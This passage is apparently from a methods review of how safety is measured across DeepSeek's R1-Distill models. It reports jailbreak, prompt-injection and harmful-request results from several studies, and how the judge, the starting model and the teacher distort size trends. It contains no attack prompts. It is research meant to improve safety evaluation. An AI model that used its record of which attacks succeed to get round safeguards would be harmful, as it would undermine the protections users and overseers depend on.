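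An experiment on the length of reasoning gives some indirect evidence for the explanation. When Jiang and colleagues made the students reason for longer, StrongREJECT scores rose by 6 to 15 points for the three smallest students and by 26 to 32 points for the three largest. Larger students seem to make better use of additional reasoning. But every student in the experiment was safest when it didn't reason at all, so good reasoning can't be necessary for a safe response.

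### How the length of reasoning changes the trend

Jiang and colleagues controlled the length of reasoning in three ways, without retraining the models. They prevented thinking by starting each response with an empty reasoning trace. They kept it brief by supplying a short fixed thought. They extended it by stopping the model from closing its trace until they had blocked 10 attempts or the trace had reached 10,000 tokens. The table shows Safe@1 on the full StrongREJECT set with greedy decoding.

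| Student | No thinking | Brief thinking | Default | Extended thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 95.2% | 71.2% | 19.2% | 31.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 99.7% | 94.2% | 36.4% | 42.2% |
| Llama 8B | 99.7% | 98.1% | 46.6% | 61.3% |
| Qwen 14B | 99.7% | 99.4% | 42.8% | 73.2% |
| Qwen 32B | 99.7% | 99.7% | 50.5% | 76.4% |
| Llama 70B | 99.7% | 99.7% | 55.3% | 86.9% |
| Rise from 1.5B to 70B | 4.5 points | 28.5 points | 36.1 points | 55.9 points |

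The same six models can show almost no trend with size or a very steep one, depending on whether they think before answering. Without thinking, five of them score 99.7%, which leaves no room for size to make a difference. All the students, including the five with plain starting models, can evidently respond safely to direct requests. In the default setting, how often they still do so after a long chain of thought varies with size.

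Part of the improvement without thinking might come from the scoring, since an empty trace can't contain anything harmful. But that effect is too small to explain most of the improvement. When the researchers judged traces and answers separately, 63.5% of the StrongREJECT answers from the six students and R1 combined were safe, far below the 95% or more that the students scored without thinking.

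On WildJailbreak the order is different. The rise from 1.5B to 70B was 6.0 points without thinking, 26.4 with brief thinking, 18.4 by default and 12.4 with extended thinking. Shortening the reasoning to save computation will therefore change the trend a study measures, and may make it larger or smaller.

### Judging the reasoning as well as the answer

Studies also differ in which part of a response they judge. Li and colleagues call a response safe only if both the reasoning trace and the final answer are safe. Kini and colleagues judge only the final answer because that is the output they expect users to receive. *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* likewise defines safety by the answer alone.

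Jiang and colleagues show how much this can matter:

| Reasoning trace and answer | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 41.1% | 49.0% |
| Unsafe trace, safe answer | 22.4% | 8.1% |
| Safe trace, unsafe answer | 1.7% | 6.5% |
| Both unsafe | 34.8% | 36.5% |

Judging only the answer would raise the share of safe responses from 41.1% to 63.5% on StrongREJECT and from 49.0% to 57.1% on WildJailbreak. The researchers pooled all the models for this analysis, so it doesn't show how judging only the answer affects the trend with size. It would make safety improve faster with size if large students recover from an unsafe trace more often than small ones, and flatten the trend if small students recover more often.

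Li and colleagues' results for two Qwen3 models show that a comparison between sizes can depend on whether unsafe traces are counted and whether thinking is on. On SorryBench without an added attack, the answers were unsafe 11.5% of the time at 8B and 13.3% at 32B, a gap of 1.8 points. Counting unsafe traces too raised the rates to 15.6% and 21.9%, a gap of 6.3 points. With thinking turned off, the 32B model had the lower rate, at 7.0% compared with 8.8% for the 8B model.

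Judging the trace makes sense if users can read it, as they can with the downloadable students, while judging the answer is more relevant to a service that hides the reasoning. A study can report both results at every size with little extra work, since the model has already produced the text.

### Temperature and repeated sampling

Temperature controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token, and at zero the model always picks the most probable one. Jiang and colleagues found that safety declined as temperature rose. For the 7B student, the share of requests with only safe responses fell from 30% to under 20% by a temperature of 1.2. Two other common sampling settings, which limit the choice to the most probable tokens, had little effect. The researchers tested only the 7B and 8B students, so the experiment doesn't show whether larger students are equally sensitive.

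Their main results also differ between greedy and sampled responses. From 8B to 14B, the StrongREJECT score fell by 3.8 points with greedy decoding and rose by 10.3 with sampling. The sampled test used only 60 of the 310 requests, so the difference could come from the requests as well as the decoding. Greedy decoding can also make reasoning models repeat themselves. The researchers penalized repetition in their coding tests, where they considered the problem worse, but not in their safety tests.

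A comparison can be unfair even when every model uses its developer's recommended settings. The six students share the same settings, including a temperature of 0.6, but R1 ran at a temperature of 1 in the sampled test. Since higher temperatures tended to reduce safety, the higher temperature probably didn't cause R1's high score, but it is another difference between R1 and the students.

### Errors by the judge

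Jiang and colleagues checked four automatic judges against human labels. The human labellers marked 360 responses from six reasoning models, of which only the 7B and 8B were R1-Distill students, as safe, unsafe or unsure. After the researchers removed the 88 unsure cases, Llama-Guard agreed with the human labels on 88.2% of the remaining responses, compared with 80.9% for a judge from the HarmBench project, 80.5% for OpenAI's moderation service and 70.2% for a method that looks for typical refusal phrases. Llama-Guard's accuracy on all 360 responses may be lower, because the unsure cases made up almost a quarter of them.

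An error rate of 11.8% affects the size of a trend as well as individual scores. Suppose the judge mislabels 11.8% of safe responses and 11.8% of unsafe ones at every model size. If the true share of safe responses is p, the measured share is 0.882p + 0.118(1 − p), so the measured difference between two models is 76.4% of the true difference. The measured rise of 36.1 points on StrongREJECT would then correspond to a true rise of about 47 points.

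But the judge's error rate can't be the same for every response, because then no model could score above 88.2%, and five students scored 99.7% without thinking. Short refusals without a reasoning trace are probably among the easiest responses to judge. If larger students give more of these easy responses, the error rate will change with model size and could create or hide part of the trend.

*Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* found this problem in ordinary chat models. One person rechecked about 80 responses from each of 12 models, and the study measured that person's agreement with the judge using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.91 for Qwen2.5-72B, where 12.6% of jailbreaks succeeded, and 0.71 for Qwen2.5-0.5B, where 70.8% did. Across the 12 models, agreement was strongly negatively correlated with attack success.

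The study also classed 31.1% of the smallest model's responses as neither a clear refusal nor clear compliance, against 1.4% for the 72B model. When it subtracted these shares from each model's attack success rate, as a deliberately harsh test, the larger model was still safer, but the gap shrank from 58.2 points to 28.5. Small distilled models may also give many unclear responses, especially if they repeat themselves or run out of space before they answer.

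Changing the judge can even remove a difference between two students. *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* scored the same responses with two versions of Llama Guard and with a search for refusal keywords. The table shows how much higher the 8B student scored than the 7B student on each set of harmful requests, without the SafeRemind defence.

| Requests | Llama Guard 3 | Llama Guard 4 | Refusal keywords |
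|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | +14.0 | +2.0 | 0.0 |
| HarmBench | +12.5 | +12.0 | +9.0 |
| AdvBench | +19.1 | +14.8 | +3.1 |
| XSTest, harmful requests | +1.5 | −1.5 | +12.5 |

On JailbreakBench, the 8B student's advantage is 14 points with one judge and zero with another. The keyword search measures something narrower than safety, because a response can be harmless without containing a standard refusal. But the two versions of Llama Guard are supposed to measure the same thing, and their estimates of the advantage still differ by 12 points.

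Reasoning traces make the judge's task harder. Li and colleagues found that their judge, Qwen3Guard, sometimes marked a trace as unsafe for discussing a harmful request that the model then refused. For one such refusal, its verdict was "safe" about 80% of the time, "controversial" about 10% and "unsafe" about 10%. They had the judge classify each response nine times and took the majority verdict. This removes most of the random variation, but it can't correct the judge's consistent mistakes.

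People therefore need to check responses from every student and count the judge's false alarms and missed cases separately for each. If they check only one or two sizes, or only the clearest responses, they can't rule out that the judge's accuracy changes with size.

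## Separate the effect of size from the effect of the starting model

A safety trend across the R1-Distill models could come from their size or from the models DeepSeek built them on, because the two change together. DeepSeek built the two smallest from mathematics models, the next three from general models and the largest from an instruction-tuned model. If mathematics models are the least safe of these and instruction-tuned models the safest, safety scores would rise with size even if size had no effect.

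### How much starting models differ at the same size

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested three 7B versions of Qwen2.5 on five sets of harmful requests. Every model received only the request and an instruction to think step by step. The table shows the share of responses that the HarmBench judge marked as harmful.

| Requests | Number | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
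|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails (mixed harms) | 1,000 | 62.6% | 26.1% | 14.3% |
| Hate speech | 178 | 41.6% | 15.7% | 10.1% |
| Controversial topics | 40 | 50.0% | 15.0% | 10.0% |
| Physical safety | 100 | 76.0% | 45.0% | 27.0% |
| General harmful questions | 100 | 52.0% | 29.0% | 14.0% |

The order is the same on all five sets. On BeaverTails, the gap between the mathematics model and the general one is 36.5 points, and the gap between the general model and its instruction-tuned version is 11.8 points, each with a standard error of about 2. Size had a much smaller effect in the same experiment. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct gave harmful responses to 9.9% of the BeaverTails requests, 4.4 points less than the 7B version.

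A base model can have a low harm rate without refusing, because it may go off topic or produce nothing useful. According to *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), base models do not refuse harmful requests by default, but *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) cites later evidence that they refuse some.

The 2024 paper also found that base models already represent harmful and harmless requests differently, along the same internal direction that controls refusal in chat models. Safety training seems to attach refusal to a distinction the model has already learned. This may help explain why students with plain starting models refuse at all, since a few refusals among DeepSeek's examples could have been enough to teach them to refuse.

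### Whether the difference survives distillation

The harm rates above are for models before distillation, and training on 800,000 examples could have erased the differences between them. Two studies give conflicting evidence on what students keep from their starting models.

In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained six small instruction-tuned models on safety reasoning written by stronger models. The students still gave some unsafe responses, and they tested whether these came from the starting models. For each response, they measured how much the student and its starting model differed in their next-token probabilities, averaged over the whole text. The two models' probabilities differed less on unsafe responses than on safe ones, and their internal representations at the last token were also more alike.

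The researchers then had each student answer eight times and kept the response for which the student's internal representation differed most from its starting model's. This reduced attack success by an average of 28.2% to 35.4% on three benchmarks, while choosing a response at random made almost no difference. The method still worked after the students had gone through reinforcement learning.

This is good evidence that unsafe habits can persist after distillation, but it may overstate how much the DeepSeek students kept. Pathmanathan and Huang's examples taught safe behaviour, so an unsafe response was almost by definition a failure of the training. They also trained only a small set of added parameters, which tends to preserve more of the starting model than updating all of its parameters.

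Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) found in *aiXamine* that DeepSeek's distillation changed its students' internal representations almost completely. They gave 50 adversarial prompts to the 8B and 14B students and to what they call the base models. The average similarity was 0.09 for the Llama pair and 0.07 for the Qwen pair, on a scale where 1 means identical direction and 0 means unrelated. Models that another developer distilled by a different method had similarities of 0.83 and 0.53.

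The prompts in that test were altered sentences for sentiment classification, so the result may not apply to harmful requests. The researchers also took the measurement at the end of the prompt, where a reasoning model is about to start a chain of thought and an ordinary model is about to answer. Some of the difference could therefore reflect the response format. The students' safety scores are a more direct way to look for the starting model's influence.

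### Splitting the published trend

The greedy-decoding scores from Jiang and colleagues allow a simple test. If size causes the trend, scores should rise with size among students that share a family and a kind of starting model. If the starting model causes it, scores should rise where the family or kind of starting model changes.

The steps between sizes are unequal, so it helps to convert each gain into points per tenfold increase in size:

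slope = (score of larger model − score of smaller model) ÷ log₁₀(larger size ÷ smaller size)

From 1.5B to 7B parameters, for example, the StrongREJECT score rises by 17.2 points. The base-10 logarithm of 7 ÷ 1.5 is 0.669, so the slope is 17.2 ÷ 0.669, or 25.7 points per tenfold increase in size.

Each score has a standard error of √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the share of safe responses and n is the number of prompts. The standard error of the difference between two scores is the square root of the sum of the two scores' squared standard errors. As a rule of thumb, a difference smaller than two standard errors could easily be due to chance. The table gives each slope ± its standard error.

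| Step | What changes besides size | StrongREJECT slope | WildJailbreak slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B to 7B | Neither family nor kind of start | 25.7 ± 5.3 | 1.2 ± 6.7 |
| Qwen 7B to 14B | Mathematics to general start | 21.3 ± 13.0 | 17.3 ± 14.8 |
| Qwen 14B to 32B | Neither family nor kind of start | 21.4 ± 11.1 | 6.7 ± 12.4 |
| Llama 8B to 70B | Plain to instruction-tuned start | 9.2 ± 4.2 | 19.5 ± 4.6 |

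On StrongREJECT, the Qwen models' score rises with size within each pair, by about 26 points per tenfold increase in the mathematics pair and about 21 in the general pair, although the second slope is just under two standard errors from zero. The change of starting model between 7B and 14B has no visible additional effect. At the within-pair rate, size alone would raise the score by about 7.5 points over that range, and the actual rise was 6.4.

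This is surprising because the mathematics model was much more harmful than the general one before distillation. Distillation may have removed most of that difference, or BeaverTails may measure something that StrongREJECT doesn't. The 6.4-point rise also has a standard error of 3.9, so the starting model could still have had a moderate effect.

The conclusion is weaker for sampled responses. There, the Qwen score rose by 34 points from 1.5B to 32B, and 22.7 of those came at the switch from mathematics models to general ones. Between the two general models, the score rose by less than one point. With only 60 requests, the standard error of the 22.7-point step could be as high as 9 points. The step is still too large to dismiss, and it fits an effect of the starting model better than a steady effect of size.

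On WildJailbreak with greedy decoding, the Qwen score rises by only 8.4 points from 1.5B to 32B. The switch from mathematics to general starting models accounts for 5.2 of those points, with 0.8 gained within the mathematics pair and 2.4 within the general pair. The 5.2-point rise is only about 1.2 standard errors, so it is weak evidence for an effect of the starting model. The full rise is about 1.9 standard errors, so the data don't establish that larger Qwen students resist these jailbreaks better, and they can't show what would be responsible if they do.

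The Llama gain of 18.4 points on WildJailbreak is much clearer. It is about four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But two Llama students are too few to show how much of the gain comes from size, the instruction-tuned starting model or the lower learning rate.

The StrongREJECT results give a small reason to doubt that inherited refusal training explains everything. If the 70B student had kept most of that training, it should have had a large advantage on direct requests. But its gain over the 8B was 8.7 points, and the slope was less than half the slope within either Qwen pair.

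These standard errors reflect only the choice of prompts, not mistakes by the judge or the variation that would appear if DeepSeek trained the same student twice. They are also calculated as if the models' results were independent, although every model answered the same prompts. Comparing the models prompt by prompt would probably give smaller standard errors, but it requires the individual responses.

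### Why the comparison model matters

A researcher can also test each model before and after distillation and check whether the change depends on size. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, the China Unicom study from March 2025, attempted this for all six students. The table shows the share of harmful answers in one of its tests, which used risky questions about discrimination and violations of social values.

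| Student | Instruct model used as "before" | Distilled student | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 15.77% | 7.13% | −8.64 points |
| Qwen 7B | 7.13% | 3.02% | −4.11 points |
| Llama 8B | 3.67% | 3.02% | −0.65 points |
| Qwen 14B | 0.00% | 1.30% | +1.30 points |
| Qwen 32B | 0.00% | 0.86% | +0.86 points |
| Llama 70B | 6.91% | 3.46% | −3.45 points |

Distillation appears to make small models safer and the 14B and 32B models less safe. The 70B then breaks the pattern.

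The increases at 14B and 32B involve very few answers. The percentages fit a test of 463 questions, which would mean that the 14B student gave six harmful answers and the 32B student gave four. If the 14B student and its comparison model were equally prone to harmful answers, all six would come from the same model about 3% of the time. At 32B, all four would do so about 12% of the time. Because the comparison models gave no harmful answers, distillation could only appear to have no effect or to make safety worse at these two sizes.

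The larger problem is the mismatch in starting models. For every student except the 70B, the measured change combines two things:

student − Instruct model = (student − plain starting model) + (plain starting model − Instruct model)

Only the first bracket is an effect of distillation. The second is the effect of leaving out instruction tuning, and it can reverse the result. Suppose a distilled 7B model gave harmful responses to 20% of the BeaverTails requests. That would be 5.7 percentage points more than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct but 6.1 points less than the plain Qwen2.5-7B. The same could be true of the 14B student in the Chinese test. If plain Qwen2.5-14B gave harmful answers to even 2% of the questions, distillation would have made the model safer.

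The mismatch also distorts the averages in the China Unicom study, which show the harm rate falling from 5.58% to 3.13% and accuracy at identifying risky content falling from 76.17% to 74.00%.

Later studies have the same difficulty. Kini and colleagues compare distilled reasoning models with instruction-tuned ones on HADES, a set of malicious prompts on topics such as violence and fraud. The comparison measures the effect of distillation only where the distilled model was trained from the instruction-tuned model it is compared with.

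Deniz and colleagues report that safety fell from 96.6 for Llama-3.1-8B to 73.4 for the 8B student, on a scale from 0 to 100. They describe the two as sharing a base architecture but don't specify which version of Llama-3.1-8B they tested. It was probably the Instruct version, because it also scored 90.3 for answering harmless requests, and a model without instruction tuning would be unlikely to score so high on both. If so, the 23-point gap includes the effect of instruction tuning that the student never received, which also affects their similarity figures for the two models.

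Li and colleagues compared three of the Qwen students with their plain starting models. Under prompt-suffix attacks, distillation made little difference for the 7B and 14B models and made the 32B safer. They found a large loss of safety at 70B, where the comparison model was instruction-tuned. They conclude that distillation generally damages safety, but these results suggest that it may mainly weaken refusal training a model already has. A plain starting model has little of that training to lose.

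### The 70B student before and after distillation

*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the 70B student with its actual starting model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and used GPT-4o to classify most of the responses.

| Test | Number of tests | Measure | Before distillation | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AirBench (regulations and company policies) | 5,694 | Safe responses | 52.9% | 46.0% |
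| MITRE (help with cyberattacks) | 377 | Safe responses | 27.1% | 22.3% |
| Misuse of a code interpreter | 500 | Safe responses | 70.4% | 43.2% |
| Phishing conversations | 200 | Conversations with no attack | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Prompt injection | 251 | Attack success | 25.1% | 39.0% |
| WildGuard jailbreaks | 810 | Attack success | 82.1% | 74.6% |

The student was less safe on five of the six tests. The loss on the code interpreter test was 27.2 points, about nine standard errors. The loss on the MITRE test was about 1.5 standard errors and could be due to chance. In the prompt injection test, where attackers add instructions that conflict with the model's task, the whole increase in attack success came from instructions placed directly in the user's message. Their success rate rose from 15.8% to 33.7%, while the rate for instructions hidden in other text stayed at 58.2%.

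Zhou and colleagues conclude that distillation reduced safety in all their tests, but attack success in the jailbreak test fell by 7.6 points, or 3.7 standard errors. They found that reasoning models sometimes flagged the danger in their reasoning and then gave a relatively safe answer. The starting model was also so vulnerable to these jailbreaks that distillation could not have made it much more vulnerable.

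The effect also varied by subject. On AirBench, the starting model was more than 20 points safer in some categories, including security risks, but 11 points less safe on hate and toxicity. In the China Unicom study, the student's accuracy at identifying discrimination fell from 76.5% to 62.2%, while its accuracy on safety requirements for specific services rose from 71.7% to 88.9%. A single overall score for this pair depends heavily on how many questions come from each category.

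Jiang and colleagues compared the student with two earlier models. From responses to StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak, they kept 350 pairs that their safety judge had flagged and used GPT-4o to judge which response in each pair was safer. GPT-4o rated Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct safer in 45.7% of pairs and the student safer in 32.3%, and the rest were presumably ties. The difference is about 2.8 standard errors.

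The student won 76.6% of the comparisons against plain Llama-3.1-70B, from which Meta developed Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Whether the student looks safer or less safe therefore depends on the baseline. These are win rates on selected responses, so they don't measure the share of all responses that were safe. But the order of the three models is consistent with the 70B student having lost some of its inherited safety training and kept the rest.

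If that is right, part of the 70B's lead over the smaller students is not due to size. The missing experiment is to distil the base Llama-3.1-70B on the same examples. Comparing that model with the 8B student would keep the family and the kind of starting model fixed, and comparing it with the released 70B would show approximately what the instruction-tuned start contributed.

### How to separate the two effects

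A researcher who has only the released students can still separate much of the starting model's effect from that of size.

1. **Test the actual starting model.** Use the same prompts, sampling settings and judge as for the student. Plain models don't expect a chat format, so give both models a simple common prompt, as Cho and colleagues did, and test the student again in its normal format. People should read some of the plain model's responses, because a judge may count nonsense as safe. If the study also tests an Instruct version, those results belong in a separate column.

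2. **Report the level and the change at every size.** The level is the student's score, and the change is that score minus the starting model's. Suppose the starting models score 40% and 60% at two sizes, and their students score 50% and 70%. The students improve by 20 points with size, but distillation added 10 points to both. The starting models already had the whole trend.

3. **Compare responses prompt by prompt.** Suppose that, out of 250 prompts, the larger model alone is safe on 30 and the smaller model alone is safe on 17. The difference is 13 prompts, or 5.2 points. Its standard error is √(30 + 17 − 13² ÷ 250) ÷ 250, which is 2.7 points. Treating the two sets of responses as independent would give about 4.5 points when both models are safe around half the time. Without this pairing, a study would need about 1,450 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that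 size.

4. **Calculate the size trend within each kind of starting model.** For the Qwen students, this means one slope for the mathematics pair and another for the general pair. If the slopes agree, the researcher can combine them and then check whether the score jumps at the switch. If they disagree, or if their errors are too large to tell, the study should report them separately.

5. **Keep Qwen and Llama on separate lines.** A study that pools them should say so and give the separate slopes as well. On WildJailbreak, a single line through all six students rises by 10.9 points per tenfold increase in size. The four Qwen students alone rise by 6.6 points, and the two Llama students by 19.5.

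## Work out what the single teacher contributed

Testing the starting models shows what the students inherited from them, but all six R1-Distill models also learned from the same 800,000 examples. Those examples shaped their reasoning habits and style of refusal, and left out the same kinds of request for all six. Comparing the models across sizes therefore measures how well each size absorbed one set of examples. Another teacher might have produced students that were safer at every size, or whose safety rose more steeply with size or even fell.

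Six students distilled from one teacher provide six observations about size but only one about the teacher. Testing them on more prompts, or with a better judge, would measure the trend more precisely, but it couldn't show how another teacher's students would behave.

### The teacher's own safety record

R1 was not an especially safe teacher. DeepSeek ran its in-house safety test on DeepSeek-V3 as well as R1, both without the external filter.

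| Model | Unsafe responses to test questions | Unsafe responses under jailbreak | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6% | 36.4% | 18.8 points |
| R1 | 25.2% | 85.9% | 60.7 points |

R1 gave unsafe responses to the plain questions 1.4 times as often as DeepSeek-V3, and 2.4 times as often under jailbreak. Both models were built on DeepSeek-V3-Base, so the difference comes from their later training.

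If larger students imitate R1 better, they should become safer on direct requests, where R1 is fairly safe, but gain little on jailbreaks, where it is weak. The SafeChain scores fit this pattern. On direct requests, the students' scores rose with size towards R1's much higher score. On jailbreak prompts, the students' trend was flatter, and the 70B student finished 4.4 points above R1, a difference of about one standard error. Better imitation could explain both trends even if larger models are not generally safer.

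The finished R1 is an imperfect guide to what the students copied, because their training examples probably came from DeepSeek-V3 and a checkpoint of R1 that predates its safety training. The checkpoint may have been less cautious than R1 on direct requests, while DeepSeek-V3 was more resistant to jailbreaks than R1. DeepSeek hasn't released the checkpoint, so outside researchers can't compare the students with the model that wrote most of their training examples.

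### Three explanations for one trend

Safety may rise with size for at least three reasons: size itself makes models safer, larger students copy their teacher better, or larger students keep more of their starting model. All three could be true at once, but they lead to different predictions.

| Test | If larger models are safer | If larger students copy the teacher better | If larger students keep more of their starting model |
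|---|---|---|---|
| Use a less safe teacher | Safety still rises with size | The rise shrinks or reverses | The largest students change least |
| Use instruction-tuned starting models throughout | Safety still rises with size | The largest students change least | The largest students gain most |
| Look only at prompts that the teacher answered unsafely | Larger students are safer | Larger students are less safe | The result depends on the starting model |

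The last test requires no new training. Let t be the share of prompts that the teacher answers safely. Let a be the student's safe share on those prompts and b its safe share on the rest. The student's overall score is then:

S = t·a + (1 − t)·b

Suppose the teacher is safe on 60% of prompts. A small student is safe on 60% of the prompts where the teacher was safe (a) and 40% of those where it was unsafe (b), for an overall score of 52%. A larger student could reach 58% by becoming safer on both groups, with a = 66% and b = 46%, or by copying the teacher more closely, with a = 90% and b = 10%. In the second case, the larger student is much less safe than the small one on prompts where the teacher was unsafe, even though its overall score is higher.

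Prompts that defeat the teacher are probably harder for any model, so b will usually be lower than a even without copying. The evidence for copying is a fall in b as the students get larger. R1 is the closest available substitute for the real teacher. A researcher should sample it several times per prompt, because one response may not represent its usual behaviour. Jiang and colleagues already have responses from R1 and all six students to the same prompts, so they could run this test without generating new ones.

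Testing whether larger students keep more of their starting models requires access to the models' next-token probabilities. Pathmanathan and Huang measure the difference between a student and its starting model with the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every possible next token the same probability:

D = (1/L) · Σ KL(student's next-token probabilities ‖ starting model's next-token probabilities)

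The sum runs over all L tokens of a prompt and response. If D falls with size on the same set of texts, the larger students stayed closer to their starting models. This is plausible for DeepSeek's students, because DeepSeek used lower learning rates for the larger ones.

Neither a low D nor the similarity that Pathmanathan and Huang found proves that a particular unsafe response came from the starting model. To test causation, researchers would change the starting model and check whether the unsafe responses changed too.

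As a useful comparison, they applied their method of choosing the response least like the starting model's to ordinary Instruct models, with the pretrained versions as the starting models. Attack success barely changed, with the average change between a 0.5% increase and a 2.3% reduction. They suggest that the link between unsafe responses and the starting model may be a by-product of teaching a model to reason. Another possibility is that full instruction tuning changes a model more than their own lighter training did.

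### Seven teachers and four student sizes

At least one study has used several teachers to train students of several sizes. Pathmanathan and Huang used seven teachers to train Qwen2.5-Instruct models at 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B and 14B. The teachers were the six R1-Distill models and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba.

Each teacher received harmful and harmless prompts along with a written safety policy and reasoned about the policy before answering. The researchers used a version of Llama Guard to remove unsafe responses, then trained the students on the remaining reasoning and answers without showing them the policy. This is a form of deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about safety rules before it responds.

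The table shows the attack success rate on 2,000 WildJailbreak prompts. Each figure comes from one sampled response per prompt and has a standard error of about one point.

| Teacher | 0.5B | 1.5B | 7B | 14B | Change from 7B to 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.1% | 51.1% | 24.8% | 35.4% | +10.6 points |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 14.4% | 26.4% | 20.0% | 22.2% | +2.2 points |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 16.4% | 21.9% | 22.4% | 17.8% | −4.6 points |
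| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 11.6% | 26.5% | 25.0% | 9.8% | −15.2 points |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14.0% | 20.8% | 25.1% | 15.4% | −9.7 points |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 15.4% | 24.0% | 35.5% | 21.0% | −14.5 points |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 13.7% | 18.8% | 28.6% | 19.3% | −9.3 points |
| QwQ-32B | 37.6% | 67.3% | 35.5% | 54.2% | +18.7 points |

The teacher affects both how safe the students are and how their safety changes with size. Doubling the student's size from 7B to 14B lowers attack success by 15.2 points with the Llama 8B teacher and raises it by 18.7 points with QwQ. Both changes are more than ten standard errors, so the choice of prompts can't explain them. A researcher who used only one of these teachers could have concluded that larger students are much safer or much less safe, depending on the teacher.

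Safer teachers didn't reliably produce safer students. On the training prompts, the larger teachers gave fewer harmful responses than the smaller ones. But attack success across the four Qwen students averaged 24.0% with the 32B R1-Distill teacher and 20.8% with the 1.5B one. The researchers had removed unsafe responses from the training data, so the teachers' influence must have come from other features of their text, such as how they reasoned about a request or worded a refusal.

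The weakest teacher's students also lost general ability. The 14B student solved 44.2% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems after learning from the 1.5B teacher, compared with 87.1% after learning from the 32B one. A student can score well for safety partly because it has become less able to answer anything usefully.

The best teacher also depended on the student's family. The researchers trained two other students of about 1B parameters, one from Meta's Llama family and one from Google's Gemma family. With the Llama 8B teacher, attack success on WildJailbreak was 11.0% for the Llama student and 41.0% for the Gemma student. With the Llama 70B teacher, it was 47.3% for Llama and 20.3% for Gemma. One teacher can therefore affect two families differently even when both students receive the same kind of data, which is another reason to keep DeepSeek's Qwen and Llama students on separate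 lines.

QwQ's results need some caution because its 1.5B student solved only 5.7% of the grade-school mathematics problems, while the 1.5B students of the 7B, 14B and 32B R1-Distill teachers solved about 45%. The researchers limited responses to 2,048 tokens, and QwQ tends to reason at length, so its students may often have run out of tokens before answering. Without QwQ, the trends still differ, but the change from 7B to 14B ranges from −15.2 to +2.2 points.

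If larger students are influenced more by their teachers, the choice of teacher should matter more for them than for smaller students. The six R1-Distill teachers allow a rough test of this. The gap between the best and worst of them was 4.8 points for the 0.5B student, 7.7 for the 1.5B, 15.5 for the 7B and 12.4 for the 14B. This mostly fits the prediction, but when QwQ is included, the gap is larger for the 1.5B student (48.5 points) than for the 7B (15.5).

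Differences between teachers also remained after a further stage of reinforcement learning. Attacks on the 1.5B student then succeeded 10.2% of the time when its teacher was Llama 8B, 19.3% when it was Qwen 1.5B and 25.2% when it was Qwen 32B.

This experiment shows that a trend with size can depend on the teacher, but not how much DeepSeek's trend depends on its teacher. The experiment's students learned safety reasoning, whereas most of DeepSeek's examples were mathematics and code. Six of the seven teachers had also learned from R1's text, so they are less varied than seven unrelated teachers would be. The equivalent experiment for general reasoning would train the same starting models on two unrelated teachers' answers to the same questions, then run the safety tests at every size.

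### A safe teacher can make students less safe

In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a teacher, OpenAI's o1-mini, that was safer than any of their three main students. They trained the students on only the teacher's answers, without reasoning traces, to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. They then tested the students on 3,150 prompts from another multilingual set.

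On that test, jailbreaks succeeded against o1-mini 3.1% of the time. After training, the success rate rose from 5.0% to 21.6% for Gemma-2-2B and from 5.7% to 8.3% for Qwen3-8B. Llama-3-8B went from 12.5% to 13.9%, a change that could be due to chance.

Larger students also became less safe, by 8.4 points for Llama-2-13B, 6.8 for Gemma-3-12B and 0.9 for Qwen3-14B. Results for the two Qwen3 models suggest that a larger student may lose less safety, but two sizes aren't enough to establish a trend. The Gemma and Llama pairs mix model generations, so they don't isolate the effect of size.

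Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the damage to the style of the teacher's responses. A judge classed 57.2% of them as simple refusals and 33.1% as "boundary" examples, which were safe but discussed a subject close to the harmful one. Removing the boundary examples lowered the jailbreak success rate for two models. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that the students magnified the teacher's few weaknesses and forgot some of their earlier safety training.

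R1 has a similar style. In DeepSeek's test on plain questions, about 69% of its responses were safe answers that engaged with the question, and very few were flat refusals. If the general examples have the same style, DeepSeek's students learned to discuss risky subjects carefully more often than they learned to refuse. Careful discussion is difficult to imitate well, and a small student might copy the willingness to discuss a subject without the judgement about where to stop. Nobody has shown that this happened, but it would make safety rise with size for a reason specific to R1's style.

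When the same training was repeated with different random seeds in the study, the standard deviation of the jailbreak success rate was 1.1 points for Gemma-2-2B and 0.3 for Qwen3-8B. If the variation is similar in other experiments, it is far too small to explain differences of 15 points or more between teachers.

### Changing the distillation method

Deniz and colleagues compared two ways of making distilled models from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. One was DeepSeek's, and the other was iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), from the company Deep Cogito. In IDA, a model uses extra computation to produce better answers and then trains on them.

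Their most striking result was for adversarial robustness. On a scale from 0 to 100, Llama-3.1-8B scored 56.9 and DeepSeek's 8B student scored 2.6. DeepSeek's 14B student scored 7.9, also far below its starting model. Deep Cogito's method moderately lowered Llama's score and raised Qwen's.

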